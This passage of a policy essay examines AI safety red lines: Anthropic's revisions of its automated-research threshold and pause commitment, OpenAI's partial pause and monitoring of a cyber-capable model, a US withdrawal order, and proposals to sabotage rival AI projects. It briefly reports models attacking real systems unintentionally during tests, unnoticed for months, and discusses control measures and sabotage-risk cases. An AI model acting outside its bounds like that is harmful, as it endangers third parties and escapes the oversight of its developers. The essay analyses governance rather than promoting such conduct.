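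Manheim answered that he favours red lines backed by enforcement. He objects to drawing more without any means of enforcing them, because each line that people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful. He worries that if an AI-assisted chemical attack killed dozens of people, the public would treat it as one more crossed line. Von Wendt conceded that people could grow numb in this way. Manheim proposes that governments first become able to monitor AI systems and shut them down.

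The two agree on the need for enforcement but disagree about whether to draw lines before it exists. Many of the lines on Manheim's list were suggestions or milestones, and nobody had promised to respond if they were crossed. Crossing them is therefore little evidence of whether anyone would carry out a real threat, just as the building of the Berlin Wall did not test an American commitment. The evidence on reputation supports his worry mainly where the same party backs away from the same kind of limit more than once, so the companies' own policies are a better test of it than proposals in general.

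Von Wendt's comparison with murder leaves out the police and courts that already exist to enforce criminal law. His rules for developers are more promising. A limit on computing power is arbitrary, but outsiders can check it more easily than they can check a model's ability to help a novice.

### How Anthropic moved its research threshold

Anthropic publishes every version of its safety policy, so readers can follow one threshold from when models were far from it to when they came near it.

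| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version, with self-replication as a trigger and a commitment to pause training if safeguards fell behind |
| October 2024 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint; AI research becomes a threshold |
| March 2025 | The research threshold splits into two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite; acceleration now means two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
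| 2 April 2026 | Doubling refers to the progress of AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| 8 July 2026 | AI's contribution doesn't count as a crossing if overall progress is constant or slowing |

Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer useful. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

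A reader of Manheim's essay went through Anthropic's account of that survey. Eleven of the sixteen respondents thought the model could not replace an entry-level colleague within three months, and five thought it probably or certainly could. Anthropic questioned the five again but not the eleven. Checking only the surprising answers makes a company more likely to conclude that nothing has changed, though there may have been a good reason to check them.

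Two weeks after the February announcement, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold. The threshold is now met only when a model can replace the entire research staff or the pace of AI progress doubles.

The July revision shows how much the wording of that second condition matters. Anthropic measures progress by combining growth in computing power with improvements in method. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and better methods triple its effect, so ordinary progress is ninefold a year. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, which is 81-fold. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and that the tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, because ninefold is two years of threefold progress. But Anthropic would not count this as a crossing,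 because the overall rate is no higher than before.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and it expects the old trend to continue if AI tools only make up for a slowdown. The overall rate of progress is also easier to measure than the rate there would have been without AI. But the revision allows AI to do much more of the research before anyone has to respond, and people who fear automated research wanted early warning of that.

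Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing the entry-level threshold obliged the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6 even though it maintained that the model was below the threshold. It also records and explains each change to the policy, so it would be unfair to call the threshold's removal simple evasion. Still, Anthropic removed the threshold when models were close to it, and Anthropic was also the company that had to respond if they crossed it. South Korea's president had redefined his red line on the North's missiles in much the same way.

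Mowshowitz expects this to continue. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks a leading developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. If a model seems dangerous but is technically below the threshold, he expects the developer to act as though it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release so far. But this approach leaves the response to the developer's judgement at the time, when a trigger was meant to settle it beforehand.

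Anthropic changed the response as well as the threshold. Its February rewrite removed the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety measures could not keep up. An executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, and its own measures fall short of theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

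This fits the earlier model of why declarers hold back. A company that stops alone loses its position and prevents little, because its rivals carry on. But the promise doesn't cover a close race against careless competitors, where a halt may matter most. It also depends on evidence that nobody reliably collects about other companies' unreleased models.

### OpenAI's pause and the June withdrawal

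On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and set up monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning. On 3 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and released it with additional safeguards.

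OpenAI acted while it was still uncertain, whereas the White House in April 2013 waited for corroborated facts about sarin. But OpenAI paused only part of the work, although the policy that the organisers of the *Global Call* had cited as a model was to halt further development until safeguards met a critical standard. It had promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing, but its own leadership made the final decision, within 27 days, that the standard was met. The episode is good evidence that a developer's trigger can produce a quick response, but weaker evidence that the response can last.

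The US government acted much more abruptly in June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Three days later it suspended access to both after a government order under export-control law, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records. The order came from the Commerce Department, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

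No public capability threshold required this. An executive order that month had set out a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the models' system card, Anthropic had placed them below its thresholds for new biological weapons and automated research. It had also warned that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the government may have had serious grounds for concern. But a rival developer could not tell from the public record which capability to avoid.

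The withdrawal meets most of the conditions of the historical cases that ended in enforcement. Anthropic depended on the government's permission to sell its models, the government could act without a coalition, and everyone could see whether the models were available. In those respects it resembles American pressure on South Korea in 1975 more than any threat against Iran. Unlike South Korea, however, Anthropic did not receive a clear demand. The order also applied to access to the models, which is easier to check than whether a developer has stopped training the next one.

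### Which way the differences cut

*Developers often declare limits on themselves.* A chief executive who pauses a training run doesn't risk artillery fire on Seoul, needs no votes in the Security Council, and knows more about the model than any inspector could. But a government that threatens another country gains if the target stops, while a company that stops itself loses money. Its position resembles President Reagan's when he had to certify that Pakistan had no bomb. Overall, this makes enforcement less likely unless someone else can hold the company to its promise. Past revisions have also affected how people judge new promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some now give no weight to any developer's promises.

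*AI capabilities rise continuously and are profitable.* Both features make lines harder to hold. Iran's move from 20 to 60 percent enrichment was at least a distinct step, and Iran announced it. A model can improve a little with each round of training, with no round standing out as the one to forbid. Iran also suffered sanctions as it advanced, whereas an AI developer earns more, so a halt becomes more expensive each year, much as striking North Korea became more dangerous after each milestone. But the profits give governments some leverage, because a company that depends on selling its models has a lot to lose from an order like the one in June.

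*No international inspectorate exists for AI.* This is a serious disadvantage compared with the nuclear cases, where the IAEA found undeclared plutonium work in North Korea and measured Iran's enriched uranium stock to the kilogram. Outsiders learn about advanced AI models largely from what developers choose to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons, which became public through the company's own risk report. Developers can also miss incidents themselves. According to a letter from the office of Representative Greg Casar, models began attacking real systems unintentionally during Anthropic's tests in April 2026, and this went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

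Some outside checking happens by invitation. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research and published its original and updated opinions (METR 2026). Anthropic says it wants such reviews to carry weight, but calls them an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist. Its policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information. The company must also arrange a public or private review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, but Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not ask for a review of the August report. Unless the trust asks, Anthropic need not admit reviewers until it has itself concluded that a model crossed that threshold, which is too late for them to help decide whether it did.

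*A halt can be justified on weaker evidence than an airstrike because it can be reversed.* Suppose a danger would do 100 units of harm. A strike that does 30 units of harm is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 30 percent likely. A month's halt that does 5 units of harm, and gives the developer time to fix the problem, is worthwhile at anything above 5 percent. Governments and companies therefore have less excuse to wait for certainty than Obama had in 2013. But a halt is also easy to end early. Israel's bombs left Osirak unable to operate regardless of later decisions, while a paused model remains on the developer's computers, and the pressure to release it grows as rivals catch up.

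*Chips and data centres can be monitored.* In principle this makes enforcement easier, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and track more easily than computer code. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips to uranium and suggest that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and require features that report a chip's location. But a chip count measures only one of the things that determine what a model can do. In Anthropic's example, better methods alone triple the effect of the same computing power each year, so if a treaty froze the number of chips, developers would still make in two years the ninefold progress they normally make in one. Like the 2015 Iran deal, an AI agreement would probably have to limit several things at once.

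### Threatening sabotage

If a rival state will not accept inspectors or halt its own companies, another government could threaten to wreck its AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. A state that bid aggressively for dominance through AI could expect rivals to sabotage its projects, with anything from hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Rivals would have a strong motive whether or not the state kept control of a very capable system, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it might let the state dominate everyone else.

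The proposal avoids several problems in the historical record. A government can act without the Security Council and doesn't need to trust the other side's reports about itself. Covert sabotage may also do less damage than bombing and be easier to deny. Deniability can make it easier for the target not to retaliate, as it did for Syria after its reactor was bombed in 2007. Data centres are also large and hard to move. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to agree in advance on how a confrontation would escalate.

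The main objection is that such a threat works only if both sides can observe the line. Under mutual assured destruction the trigger is a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for anything else. A "destabilizing AI project" may look from outside like any other group of data centres. Even with full access to its own laboratory, Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research twice since February 2026. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge whether a project had crossed the same threshold from stolen documents and electricity use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August on a model that appears to be more powerful than the company's best public one. Anthropic had disclosed the model voluntarily, which a secret government project would not do.

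Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds, watching rival projects and keeping verification up to date among the problems that have no tidy technical solution. Without defined thresholds, the threat can't work as deterrence in Schelling's sense, because the target doesn't know where to stop and has no assurance that stopping will keep it safe. It may then decide, as Saddam Hussein did after Osirak, to hide the work and speed it up. Fear could also lead a government to attack a harmless project, or to attack early because it expects to lose the ability later.

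The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre in either country would also risk nuclear retaliation, which Israel did not face in Iraq or Syria. Two of the paper's own historical examples are discouraging because the feared rival got nuclear weapons without being attacked. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

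Sabotage is therefore more believable as a single act by a frightened government than as a stable system of deterrence. Deterrence might become more stable if governments tied the threat of sabotage to things they can check, such as undeclared data centres above a certain size or a refusal to admit inspectors. Those red lines would miss some dangerous projects, but a government could know whether it had crossed them.

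### The international position in December 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. As of 5 December they have not reached one, and none is close. November's Paris declaration falls well short of it. That same month, the UN Secretary-General asked for a framework within another year, which in effect set a later date.

The deadline itself put little pressure on governments. Britain, France and Germany used snapback against Iran when they were about to lose the power to do so, but governments lose no power over AI on 31 December. They may, however, lose the chance to set a limit before models reach it. Manheim asked in his essay which red lines would be left to enforce by then. The two developers already treat their leading models as past the line for helping novices with biological weapons, but still place them below the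 line for automated research.

National governments can act sooner, as the Commerce Department showed in June. A domestic rule could bind every developer in one country at once, which would remove part of Anthropic's reason for refusing to stop alone. The concern about foreign rivals would remain, and the United States has rejected the international oversight that might remove it.
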